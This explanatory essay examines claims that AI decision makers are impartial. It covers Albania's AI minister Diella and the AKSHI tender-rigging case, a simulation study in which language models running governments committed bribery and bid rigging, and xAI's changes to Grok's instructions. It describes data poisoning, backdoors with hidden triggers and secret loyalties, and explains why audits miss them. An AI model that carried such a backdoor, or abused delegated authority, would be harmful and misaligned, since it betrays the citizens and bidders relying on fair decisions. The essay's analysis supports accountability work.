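# Claims that AI decision makers are impartial, and the trust they place in the people who build and train them

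## What a claim of impartiality asks people to trust

An impartiality claim is a public statement that an AI system decides without favouring any person, firm or party. Governments, companies and arbitration bodies make these claims when they give software a decision that people used to make, such as which bid wins a contract, which applicant gets an interview or which side in a dispute has to pay. The Albanian government made one about Diella, its AI minister for public tenders. Some organisations that screen résumés with language models say they offer "bias-free evaluations", as Rozado (2026) notes in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank.

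A claim that an AI decision maker is impartial asks people to trust its builders, meaning anyone able to change how the system behaves: developers, data curators, fine-tuners, writers of instructions and operators. Software has no relatives or debts of its own, but builders choose the examples it learns from, write its instructions and can change it later. A bidder for a public contract who no longer has to worry about an official's relatives now has to worry about the builders' relatives, and usually does not know who the builders are. Political scientists speak of capture when an interested party gains steady influence over a body whose job is to serve everyone. Capture is still possible when decisions are automated, but the interested party would have to influence the builders instead of the officials.

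### Three claims in one word

"Impartial" can mean that the decision maker has no interests of its own and gains nothing from the outcome. It can also mean that the decision maker applies the same rule to everybody, or that the rule itself is fair. People can easily mistake evidence of the first two for evidence that the rule is fair.

Suppose a ministry's scoring rule gives twenty extra points out of a hundred to any bidder that has built a bridge longer than 400 metres in the past three years, and only one firm in the country has done so. A machine that has no stake in the outcome and applies the rule the same way every time will award that firm contract after contract. The rule already favours the firm, so it wins without anyone paying a bribe when the bids are scored.

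Dutch traffic fines show the same gap without any corruption. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and sometimes a judge looked at the circumstances of a speeding case. Since then cameras and a central computer have handled nearly all of these cases, and a driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed amount. The public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) point out in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that a prosecutor could once reduce the fine of a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing, and that the new law removed this power. The computer treats all drivers alike, but in their account excessive rigidity makes the result arbitrary. They also mention in passing that the software for Dutch student finance uniformly applied one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court did not accept.

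The third claim is the hardest to settle because people disagree about what a fair rule is. Rozado describes the oldest disagreement, which is whether to treat individuals alike whatever their ethnicity or gender, or differently where that would correct social inequalities. A builder has to choose one approach or let the training data determine which one the system follows. Either way, the builder can still truthfully say that the system has no stake in the outcome and treats everyone by the same rule.

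An AI that has no interests of its own can still serve someone else's. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, accept that algorithms lack interests in the human sense, but people build them to pursue objectives, and those objectives may be a company's. A builder can even train a model to secretly advance one actor's interests, which researchers call a secret loyalty.

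### How builders make a decision system

A language model that scores bids for a ministry, for example, is made in five stages, and different people can bias it at each one.

The first stage is pre-training, in which a developer trains the model on a very large body of text. The developer's staff decide what to collect and what to filter out, but outsiders can also influence the text because much of it comes from the open web. For example, anyone can publish pages that praise a construction company and hope that a crawler picks them up. Placing material in training data to make the resulting model behave in a chosen way is called data poisoning. An outsider can try it at this stage without any access to the developer, though targeting one particular tender years later is probably difficult.

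Next, in fine-tuning, the developer or a contractor trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen data, such as past bids with experts' scores. Each example affects the model more than a web page does in pre-training, and fewer people choose the examples. If past awards went to a ruling party's friends, the model can learn that pattern without anyone intending it. Someone who intends harm can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in a cover letter. The model scores every bid without the trigger as it should.

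Then the operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user speaks to it. A sentence such as "give substantial weight to local employment" can change which firms win contracts. Changing the prompt takes a minute and no technical skill. Publishing it helps, as long as outsiders can confirm that the published text is the one in use.

Once a system is running, power lies with whoever controls its inputs and how its outputs are used. An operator can withhold a document, rerun the same bid until it gets the desired score, or override the score. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found in a survey of Dutch agencies that officials who cannot change the software can still shape its inputs. The Dutch tax administration lets computers decide about 90% of the roughly 11 million returns it receives each year. Fraud-risk rules select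 the rest for an official, so whoever writes those rules controls which returns a person reviews.

Finally, people have to trust the developer's updates. When the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a newer version, tests of the old version don't establish that the new one is impartial.

Outsiders can examine such a system in two ways. In a black-box audit, they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They might submit the same bid twice under two company names and compare the scores. Machines are much easier to test this way than officials, who would remember the first bid. But a black-box audit is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the auditor would have to stumble on the trigger, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word phrases. A white-box audit also uses the model's internal numbers and sometimes its training data. This gives the auditor more to search,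 but the auditor may not be able to work out what the numbers do.

### Why institutions adopt impersonal rules, and where the judgement goes

Institutions made the same promise long before they had AI. The historian of science Theodore Porter argued in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that organisations turn to impersonal rules when others distrust them. His main example, which he retells in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), is the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps built dams and waterways under a patronage system in which congressmen wanted projects for their own districts. A 1936 flood control act required it to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, then sent representatives to hearings and made the engineers explain their sampling methods, freight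 forecasts and interest rates.

A dispute between government agencies caused worse trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance of flood-control and irrigation benefits, but the agencies' methods of measuring those benefits gave contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade and persuaded officials that only uniform methods could prevent another.

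Porter describes the authority that economists drew from these calculations as "power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that others let them take part in decisions because they supposedly only followed rules. He adds that people have to enforce rules, and that it normally takes other experts to say where someone has broken them. The Corps spelled out its methods because well-funded opponents kept attacking its numbers. If a ministry announces an impartial AI model but gives losing bidders no means to challenge its scores, it relies on the reputation of impersonal rules without facing the kind of challenges that earned them that reputation.

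Bovens and Zouridis traced what happened to officials' judgement as rules moved into software. Before the mid-1960s, officials at the Dutch student grants department knew many of their applicants and had wide freedom. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. At first, computers stored files and printed letters. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, and after a new law in 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

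Automation got rid of a good deal of prejudice. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly once expert systems fully supported them. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues still held that the biases of individual front-line officials no longer affect who receives benefits. But the discretion had moved to system designers, who now decided what a vague term in the statute meant, which definitions to use and which databases to link. Bovens and Zouridis compare this work to drafting law and ask who checks the people who do it.

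Their own solution was to have parliament review how agencies turn statutes into code and to let any citizen consult the decision trees online. Eighteen years later, the prospects for such openness looked poor. Zouridis and colleagues studied the systems for child benefit and income tax, conventional programs with no machine learning in their decision rules, and found those rules virtually untraceable. So much code had been added over the years that even the IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest. At the agency that collects traffic fines, a small group of developers proposed changes and in practice steered much of the development, although formal authority remained with ministers and senior managers. Openness is harder still with a neural network, which contains no decision tree to publish.

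Economists and political scientists have a general model for this kind of dependence. A principal, the person whose interests are at stake, gives a task to an agent who knows more about it, and cannot watch the agent closely without redoing the work. Dowding and Taylor apply the model to algorithms, comparing them to a car mechanic. They cite three reasons, from an earlier paper by Jenna Burrell, why a user cannot see what an algorithm is doing: the company keeps it secret, the user lacks the training to understand it, or the calculations are too numerous and alien for even an expert to follow. The company that deploys the algorithm can take advantage of the user's ignorance, for instance by steering shoppers towards goods with higher markups, though the algorithm itself cannot. Dowding and Taylor therefore call such algorithms "double agents", which serve both the user and the company.

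Dowding and Taylor conclude that trust has to rest on institutions. Airline passengers rely on safety standards and the bodies that enforce them, rather than inspecting the engines themselves. Dowding and Taylor want similar third parties to judge algorithms, so that users can choose sensibly among competing ones. This only partly solves the problem for public decisions. Dowding and Taylor deliberately confine themselves to people who have some say in whether to use an algorithm, and a firm bidding for a state contract has none, because it cannot take its bid to another ministry with a better model. The firm can rely only on the inspector, who must be competent, have access to the algorithm, and also be impartial.

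### Two hundred officials and one builder

The economist Robert Klitgaard's rule of thumb is that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability (C = M + D – A). By corruption he means the misuse of office for unofficial ends. In *International Cooperation Against Corruption* (1998), he writes that it tends to occur where a person or organisation has monopoly power over a good, can decide who gets it and how much, and answers to no one. The formula dates from his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption*, and critics have challenged it, for example in the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard's Misleading "Corruption Formula"*. Its terms have no units, so it works better as a checklist than as arithmetic. By that checklist, automation takes discretion from the officials and gives the builder both discretion and a monopoly, so preventing corruption then depends on holding the builder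 accountable.

Suppose 200 officials each award five contracts worth 1 million euros apiece. Each official has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, and a corrupt official sells all five. Now suppose one model replaces them, and its builder has the same 5% chance of being corrupt. If corrupt, a greedy builder would sell all 1,000 contracts, and a careful one would sell only 5% of them.

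| Who decides | Chance that someone is corrupt | Tainted contracts, average | Tainted contracts, typical outcomes | Value that one corrupt person sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 officials | over 99.9% | 50 | 20 to 80 | €5 million |
| One greedy builder | 5% | 50 | 0 or 1,000 | €1 billion |
| One careful builder | 5% | 2.5 | 0 or 50 | €50 million |

With the officials, a moderate amount of corruption is almost certain every year. The possibility of a greedy builder gives the same average, but as a 95% chance of no corruption and a 5% chance of total corruption. The builder is the much worse risk for a government that can tolerate moderate losses every year but not the sale of its whole procurement budget.

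Holding the probability at 5% is a lenient assumption about the builder. Klitgaard calls corruption a crime of calculation and expects many officials to give in when bribes are large and the risk of being caught and the penalties are small. A builder with 1 billion euros of favours to sell has 200 times as much to sell as an official with 5 million. The risk also grows with the number of builders. If one person at each of the five stages could tilt the whole system alone, and each is independently corrupt with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 23%. Requiring two independent people to approve every change lowers the risk, since the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 400.

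The careful builder is probably the more realistic case, because someone who sells a thousand contracts would soon be found out. In this case, the average falls from 50 tainted contracts under the officials to 2.5 with the machine. Even if the builder were certain to be corrupt, there would be 50, no more than under the officials. On these numbers, the machine reduces corruption, possibly by a lot, and critics of impartiality claims have to acknowledge that.

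Cheating by a model's builder is harder to detect than cheating by officials. An auditor who suspects an official can compare that person's awards with those of 199 colleagues doing the same work. If ten or so officials are corrupt, there are also ten or so separate deals, each with its own witnesses. With the model, the auditor has no other decision makers to compare it with. The builder can also cheat only in close contests, where the winner gets 81 points and the loser 80 but honest scoring would have reversed the two, so that no single file looks wrong.

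A year without a scandal also settles little. Suppose a greedy builder has a 90% chance of being exposed within a year, and a careful one has a 20% chance. After such a year, the chance that a greedy builder is at work falls from 5% to about half a percent, while the chance that a careful one is at work falls only to 4%. A government that points to a clean record has therefore ruled out little beyond clumsy corruption.

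The comparison favors the officials by assuming that each of the 200 becomes corrupt or stays honest independently of the others. In practice, corruption spreads. Klitgaard describes systems in which bribery has become the norm and a firm that refuses to pay loses out. If a minister can corrupt a whole department, the officials are not independent, and the human system can also fail catastrophically.

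### Whether people see machines as impartial

A claim of impartiality can win trust only if people find it plausible, and the experimental evidence on whether they do is more mixed than the marketing suggests. Earlier studies mostly found that people dislike leaving moral decisions to machines. Chugunova and Luhan (2024) got a different result in *Ruled by robots*, with 212 participants, nearly all students, from a subject pool at the University of Hamburg. The participants earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle. The experimenters then paired them and asked each whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's earnings. The human was a third participant who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair.

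To test whether people chose the algorithm for its impartiality, Chugunova and Luhan gave the human decision maker a possible reason for bias. Everyone had picked a favourite between two paintings, a trivial choice that is known to create a sense of "us" and "them". In one version of the experiment, nobody learned the others' choices, and 63.3% of decisions went to the algorithm. In the other version, everybody knew who had picked which painting, including the human decision maker, and the figure was 63.9%, a negligible difference. Participants who could expect the human to favour them chose the algorithm about as often as those who could expect the opposite. Fear of a biased human therefore does not appear to explain the preference for the algorithm.

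Participants then rated the algorithm's decisions about a quarter of a point less fair than human ones on a seven-point scale, after allowing for differences in the decisions themselves. They were most annoyed by redistributions that followed no recognisable principle, which lowered perceived fairness by 1.4 points whoever made them. The algorithm made such decisions in 13% of cases and the humans in 3%.

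To build the algorithm, Chugunova and Luhan asked 506 people in Britain and Germany what a fair split would be and used the answers as probabilities. When one player had earned 100 tokens in the counting task and the other none, 76% of respondents left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%. Two identical pairs could therefore get different outcomes. The algorithm had no interests and used one procedure for everybody, but whoever picked the 506 respondents determined what counted as fair. The participants knew that the algorithm was based on a survey and had no reason to suspect the people who ran it, though a bidder for a public contract might have reason to distrust whoever built the algorithm that awards it.

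In a much larger study, Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and colleagues in Utah and Budapest surveyed more than 11,000 people in eight European countries about hiring in the public sector. They asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from an AI system and from human recruiters, and randomised which question came first. People who first thought about human recruiters worried less about AI, according to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that respondents who considered AI first were more worried about human recruiters.

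The AI systems were the same for both groups. Stoeckel warns that anyone who wants the public to accept a system may find it easier to dwell on the failings of officials than to show that the system is fair. This evidence suggests that talking about corrupt officials does increase acceptance, though the university's announcements do not give the size of the effect.

Many organisations answer such worries by keeping a person in charge of the final decision. HRD's trade-press article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites survey figures in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they reject no applicant without human review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested that safeguard on 528 people who screened résumés from equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI models, some of which the researchers had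 given racial preferences. According to HRD's account of the results, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had neutral advice or none. With severely biased advice, they chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. Bovens and Zouridis reported a milder form of the problem in 2002, from research on Dutch expert systems in which most errors arose where the software gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it anyway.

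## Albania's AI minister for public tenders

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government website where Albanians apply for official documents. A later version added a voice and an animated avatar of a woman in traditional dress, based on the actress Anila Bisha. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed it Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and gave it responsibility for public procurement. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes him as saying that Diella would help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free ...".

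Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and has to reduce corruption first. Rama told Lara Jakes of the *New York Times* in January 2026 that completely fair dealings are difficult in a country where everybody is related. The government presented Diella's lack of relatives as an advantage. In a September 2025 video that Jakes describes, the avatar says it has no ambitions or personal interests and serves citizens impartially. This is true in that Diella gains nothing from the outcome of a tender, but the people who write its scripts might.

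The Albanian constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, so Akin Gump treats the appointment as symbolic. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, as Tirana Times reported in *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), so a person is at least formally accountable for what the system does.

### Who could favour a bidder

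The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). AKSHI accesses OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and it wrote the workflows and scripts that determine how the models handle a request. Tirfaxnews reports that Rama has described the planned procurement system as also being a joint project with Microsoft.

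If a system built this way summarised or scored bids, people at six points could favour a bidder:

| Layer | Who controls it | How they could favour a bidder | What record it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | OpenAI | Train the model to prefer certain firms | Training records inside OpenAI |
| Hosting | Microsoft | Switch the model version or its filters | Azure's logs |
| Workflows and scripts | AKSHI | Change the instructions, omit a document, rerun a bid | Version history and logs, if AKSHI keeps them |
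| Terms of the tender | The public body that is buying | Set a requirement that only one firm meets | Tender documents, which the public cannot see if the tender is secret |
| Award | The evaluation commission | Overrule the system, or accept a summary it knows to be wrong | A signed decision and any appeal |
| Political control | The prime minister | Choose AKSHI's head or exempt a tender | Decrees and appointments, but nothing for a phone call |

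OpenAI has the deepest control over the system but probably the weakest motive to rig a tender. Its staff are unlikely to know who maintains servers in Tirana, and a general model with customers worldwide is poorly suited to steering one Albanian contract. AKSHI's staff know the bidders, and they could change a result by adding one sentence to the instructions, such as a preference for firms with experience of state systems. The agency would also hold most of the evidence of the change. It reports directly to Rama, as Nicole Anliker of the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* notes, so it gives bidders no protection against pressure from the prime minister's office.

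Bidders may not know everyone who built Diella. Tirana Times reports that local media closely link the project to the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, which has presented "Diella 2.0" as part of its own digital governance work.

### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 prosecutors put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects that both belonged to a criminal group that systematically rigged the agency's tenders. It named two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, as the group's leaders, but both evaded the police, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* reports that the investigation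 covered 12 tenders, mainly for server maintenance.

Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026), which summarises the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. The allegations concern what AKSHI bought and from whom, and do not include tampering with Diella.

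The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network described the alleged methods from the court file, in an article that Tirana Times reprinted as *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025). One weakness was the price ceiling, which officials set by averaging several companies' estimates of what a job would cost. The same companies then bid for the job. If the work costs 1 million euros but three companies each quote 2 million, the ceiling becomes 2 million, and a winning bid of 1.9 million looks like a saving.

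Prosecutors say that AKSHI officials also classified tenders as secret, or demanded security clearances, to shut out competitors. A tender for the Civil Aviation Authority required the contractor's employees to hold clearances, although the court found that neither the authority's data nor the location of its equipment was classified. The winner was a company that prosecutors link to Beqiri but have not charged.

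One businessman whose company lacked clearances kept appealing against AKSHI's criteria and results. On 12 August 2025, a month before Diella became a minister, men posing as investigators allegedly kidnapped him, threatened to kill him and made him withdraw his appeals.

Beqiri's company, Soft & Solution, made a profit of almost 11 million euros on revenue of nearly 18 million in 2024. Agasi founded EA Solutions in September 2023 with capital of about 10 euros, and by the end of that year it had reported a profit equal to 95.7% of its revenue. Prosecutors suspect that it existed only to pass money from Soft & Solution to Agasi. According to Alfapress' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes*, investigators also suspect that Karçanaj received 200,000 euros, several "wine boxes" of banknotes and a benefit from the purchase of three properties. By August 2026, authorities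 had ordered the seizure of more than 40 million euros in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash, IntelliNews reported.

Police caught Agasi on 26 August 2026, after what fax.al's *Fundi i arratisë për Ergys Agasin* describes as months on the run. Two days later the special anti-corruption court kept him in prison. Albeu.com's *Pas 8 muajsh në arrati* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Maks Haxhia, said prosecutors had added a charge of passive corruption. According to headlines collected in fax.al's *U arrestua me të kërkuarin Ergys Agasi në makinë*, Agasi no longer faced the hostage-taking charge, and Haxhia saw no evidence for the corruption charge.

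The Supreme Court has lifted the house arrest of Karçanaj, who no longer runs the agency. She must instead report to the judicial police twice a month and may not leave the country, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). On 17 November 2026 she was still under investigation. In August, IntelliNews reported that prosecutors had charged suspects but indicted none. The court rulings described here concern restrictions on the suspects during the case and what happens to their assets, and none is a finding of guilt.

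If all the prosecutors' allegations are true, even a flawless Diella evaluating the bids would have received a price ceiling that the bidders had already inflated and a clearance requirement that a cheaper rival could not meet. The rival would still have withdrawn its appeal under threat after the award. Diella could have ranked every bid correctly under the rules, and the same companies would still have won most of the contracts. It might have helped with one alleged abuse, officials' leniency in judging whether the favoured company met the criteria.

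The evidence in the court file also came from outside the tender software, so an audit of a bid-scoring model would not have found it. Prosecutors compared company accounts and traced a vehicle from the alleged kidnapping. When they searched for EA Solutions' offices, they found another company's name and employees who said they worked for Soft & Solution.

### What Diella does in procurement

In 2025 Rama said that AI would power 95% of the procurement process, with almost no human contact, and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of 2026, according to Tirfaxnews. In January 2026 Jakes reported that Diella would "soon" be able to summarise applications for tenders and assess which bidder was best qualified. At that point it was helping citizens use government services online, which had removed an old system of bribes for documents and appointments.

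On 17 November 2026 the government presented a new model of centralised purchasing. A specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, will plan and run purchases for ministries and other public bodies, with help from UNOPS, the United Nations agency that handles procurement. According to the government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support each step but people will make the decisions. 24 ore's *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that Rama said Diella will oversee the process and more than 40 public registers will be accessible with a click.

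Diella appeared at the presentation in a video message. *Më pak burokraci* (JavaNews.al, 2026) gives the message's figures as over 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents since January 2025, all for services to citizens on e-Albania. None of these accounts names a tender that Diella has evaluated. In late 2026, Diella looks like a busy public-services assistant with a planned role in procurement, whereas the original promise was a system that would take tenders out of human hands.

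Centralised purchasing also makes control of the AI minister's planned role more valuable, because one tool could then bias contracts for many public bodies at once. A single operator is easier to monitor than dozens of separate offices, which is a good argument for centralising as long as the monitoring is independent.

### The case for Diella, and what "auditable" means

The best argument for Diella is that it could stop officials from tampering with bidders' paperwork. A company that bids for a contract has to prove, for instance, that it has paid its taxes and holds the right licences. When officials collect these documents by hand, they can lose a rival's certificate or accept a friend's forgery. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, the government plans for Diella to gather the data directly from more than 40 digital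 registers, so that no official can manipulate a company's documents. Standard criteria would give officials less discretion, and each query could leave a digital trail. If this works, it will prevent a common kind of petty corruption and save honest firms a lot of trouble.

Jakes cites a December 2025 analysis in which experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited the AI minister, Diella, with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. The basis for this claim is unclear, since a month later Jakes still described bid assessment as a future task. She adds that nobody can measure how much corruption Diella has prevented.

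Critics objected from the start that the government had given no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation. A Facebook user quoted in Tirana Times in September 2025 summed up the worry about accountability: "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella." The registers do not remove this worry, because AKSHI, which runs Diella, also manages the government's digital infrastructure and controls many of its online systems, and may be able to alter the data Diella reads.

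Andi Hoxhaj, an expert on the Western Balkans at King's College London, viewed the scandal more favourably. He told Jakes that the government had not interfered with the investigation, and that the exposure of AKSHI's leaders showed the government accepted corruption as a problem. That is a fair point about Albania's prosecutors, and it gives a losing bidder some reason to trust SPAK, but not much reason to trust the software.

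Rama has responded to fears of manipulation by saying that Diella will be "fully auditable at every step", as the Media and Information Agency's *30th Anniversary of Public Procurement in Albania Marks Reflection on Achievements* puts it. Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports the same guarantee alongside his statement that humans will have no part in a very high percentage of the process. Calling the decisions auditable means that somebody could examine them, but it doesn't establish who will do so, what they will see or whether losing bidders can demand it. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that the government had yet to set out fully how Diella would oversee tenders.

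To check a contested award, an auditor would need the exact version of the model, the instructions in force that day, every input document and every output, including those from discarded earlier runs. Diella reached version 4.0 in less than two years, so any audit would soon be out of date. If AKSHI keeps the logs, a dishonest insider could edit them. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the model and its instructions before bids open would make later changes detectable, but it would not show that the instructions were fair.

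The government's other safeguard is the human commission. Rama says in a text from the Albanian Council of Ministers that the commission will keep the final decision and make it "based on all the information provided by Diella". The commission could check Diella's work if its members read the bids themselves, but if they read only Diella's summaries, whoever shapes those summaries can steer the decision. People with the final say often fail to resist such steering, as Wilson and colleagues found with résumé screeners.

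### Whether a model in office keeps the rules

Even honest builders would still have to worry about how the model behaves when it has authority. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) cite Diella as one reason for their experiment on this question. They had language models play entire governments. Each copy of a model represented one institution, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, with matching objectives and powers. The copies read about the current situation and recent events, then wrote what they would do. A separate program passed messages between them and decided what happened next, with instructions that did not favour any outcome.

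The agents worked under three templates. The "communist" one had 21 institutions and concentrated executive power. The "socialist" one had 23, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for labour organisations. The "federal" one had 28 and separated the branches of government as the United States does. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru stress that these settings are stylised and provide no evidence about real countries.

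They tested six models in 180 runs and cut the transcripts into 28,112 segments. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each segment against a list of 14 kinds of corruption. A run counted as showing "core corruption" if at least one segment contained a sufficiently serious case of direct abuse, such as bribery, embezzlement, bid rigging or favouritism. The percentages of such runs were:

| Model | Communist template | Socialist template | Federal template |
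|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of the government matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails almost everywhere. The results for Claude 4.5 Sonnet fit this best, since it went from 0% corrupt runs to 60% when only the template changed. But most figures come from ten runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two results are 0% to 31% and 26% to 88%. The templates also differ in many ways, so the results cannot be attributed to any one feature.

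Their explanation for the worst results is less convincing. They suggest that sufficiently capable models overwhelm the effect of good institutions, citing the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which failed in every run. But that model is small, and the two more capable models in the test, GPT-5 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly did better. Perhaps the small models were worse at following the rules of their role.

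The measure may overstate how many runs were corrupt. Human annotators checked 200 segments and agreed with 82% of the judge's positive flags, while the judge caught 74% of the segments that they considered corrupt. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru infer that their rates are slightly too low. This is reasonable for single segments, but a run has roughly 150 of them, and one flag makes the whole run count as corrupt. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of clean segments, nearly 80% of clean runs would count as corrupt. Claude's clean record in the socialist template suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least there.

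Some flagged passages also describe events in the story, such as fuel smugglers bribing transport officers. A run can therefore count as corrupt even if no model in office took or offered a bribe.

The experiment also included a simple safeguard, a charter that told agents to take no bribes, disclose conflicts of interest, cite rules and avoid collusion. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru say that such light measures help in some settings but do not reliably prevent severe failures. They do not give separate rates for runs with and without the charter.

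Even allowing generously for these problems, the results count against the idea that an official without personal interests will keep the rules. Some transcripts contained serious abuses, although the agents had no relatives or bank accounts and somebody else had written their objectives. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may behave better or worse. Diella's planned job is also much narrower than running a treasury, and a human commission is supposed to make the decisions.

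Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru recommend stress tests before anyone gives AI agents real authority. Albania has unusually good material for such a test in the files of the 12 suspect AKSHI tenders. The government could remove the names, give the files to Diella, and check whether it flags the requirement for a security clearance that the work did not need.

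## Changes to Grok's instructions and answers on political subjects

Outsiders seldom get to watch builders change a system's instructions, but they have with Grok. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the chatbot in 2023, and it answers questions on his social network, X. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) says Musk has pitched it as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to rivals he considers "woke". The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* notes that he also says it is committed to "political neutrality".

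Many people use Grok to settle disputes by tagging its account under a post and asking whether the post is true. Indicator's *Grok, is this true* cites researchers who counted 447,083 such requests between March and September 2025. xAI did not intend Grok mainly for fact-checking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes errors it made in the first days of that war.

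The preprint *@Grok Is This True* compared Grok with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0%. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading fact-checks by language models changed how accurate people's beliefs were. Anyone who can bias Grok's answers can therefore probably influence what some users believe.

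### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025 an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt (VentureBeat, *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*). The prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that the company removed it once users complained. "Elon was not involved at any point," he wrote (Fortune, 2025). He also said the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

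Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used other controls, such as fine-tuning. That is possible, but Grok also searches the web, which by then held many new articles about this question, so its answers may have changed without anyone deliberately altering them.

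The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. For several hours, the Grok bot on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects, including the renaming of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Musk has often repeated the claim of a white genocide, which the South African government denies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent the bot a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

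Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok made nearly identical points each time. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made a mistake, so that it came up far more often than intended.

Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the people involved. CNN asked xAI whether it had suspended or dismissed anyone and got no answer before publication. Reilly's *A 'Rogue Employee' Was Behind Grok's Unprompted 'White Genocide' Mentions* shows that the phrase "rogue employee", which spread through the headlines, came from Grok's own reply to xAI's post, and a chatbot's remarks about its maker's staff are poor evidence.

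If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each reader would have seen one opinionated answer on a controversial subject, and few would have suspected that someone had changed Grok's instructions. The changes the public knows about are therefore probably the ones that were made clumsily.

### July 2025

In early July xAI updated Grok's public instructions again, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", PolitiFact reports. Users soon complained of a shift to the right. In one reply that Fortune (2025) describes, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

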